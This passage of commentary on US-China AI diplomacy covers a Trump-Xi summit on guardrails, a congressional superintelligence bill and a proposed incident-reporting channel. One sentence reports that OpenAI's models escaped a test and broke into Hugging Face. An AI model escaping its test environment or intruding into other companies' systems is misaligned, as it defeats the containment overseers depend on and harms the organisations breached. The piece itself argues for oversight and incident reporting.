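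Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", without giving details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Even a sincere promise of this kind would cover only how armed forces use AI, so a country could keep it while building superintelligence as fast as possible.

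In Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also mentions superintelligence. Unlike a summit, the bill could bind American companies, but only if it becomes law.

For now, the incident channel may be the most useful of these steps, because it could help under almost any forecast. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, another American company. If a similar escape reached a Chinese company, the Chinese government would need to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. The U.S. and Chinese governments could agree now on which incidents to report and how soon, without first agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.
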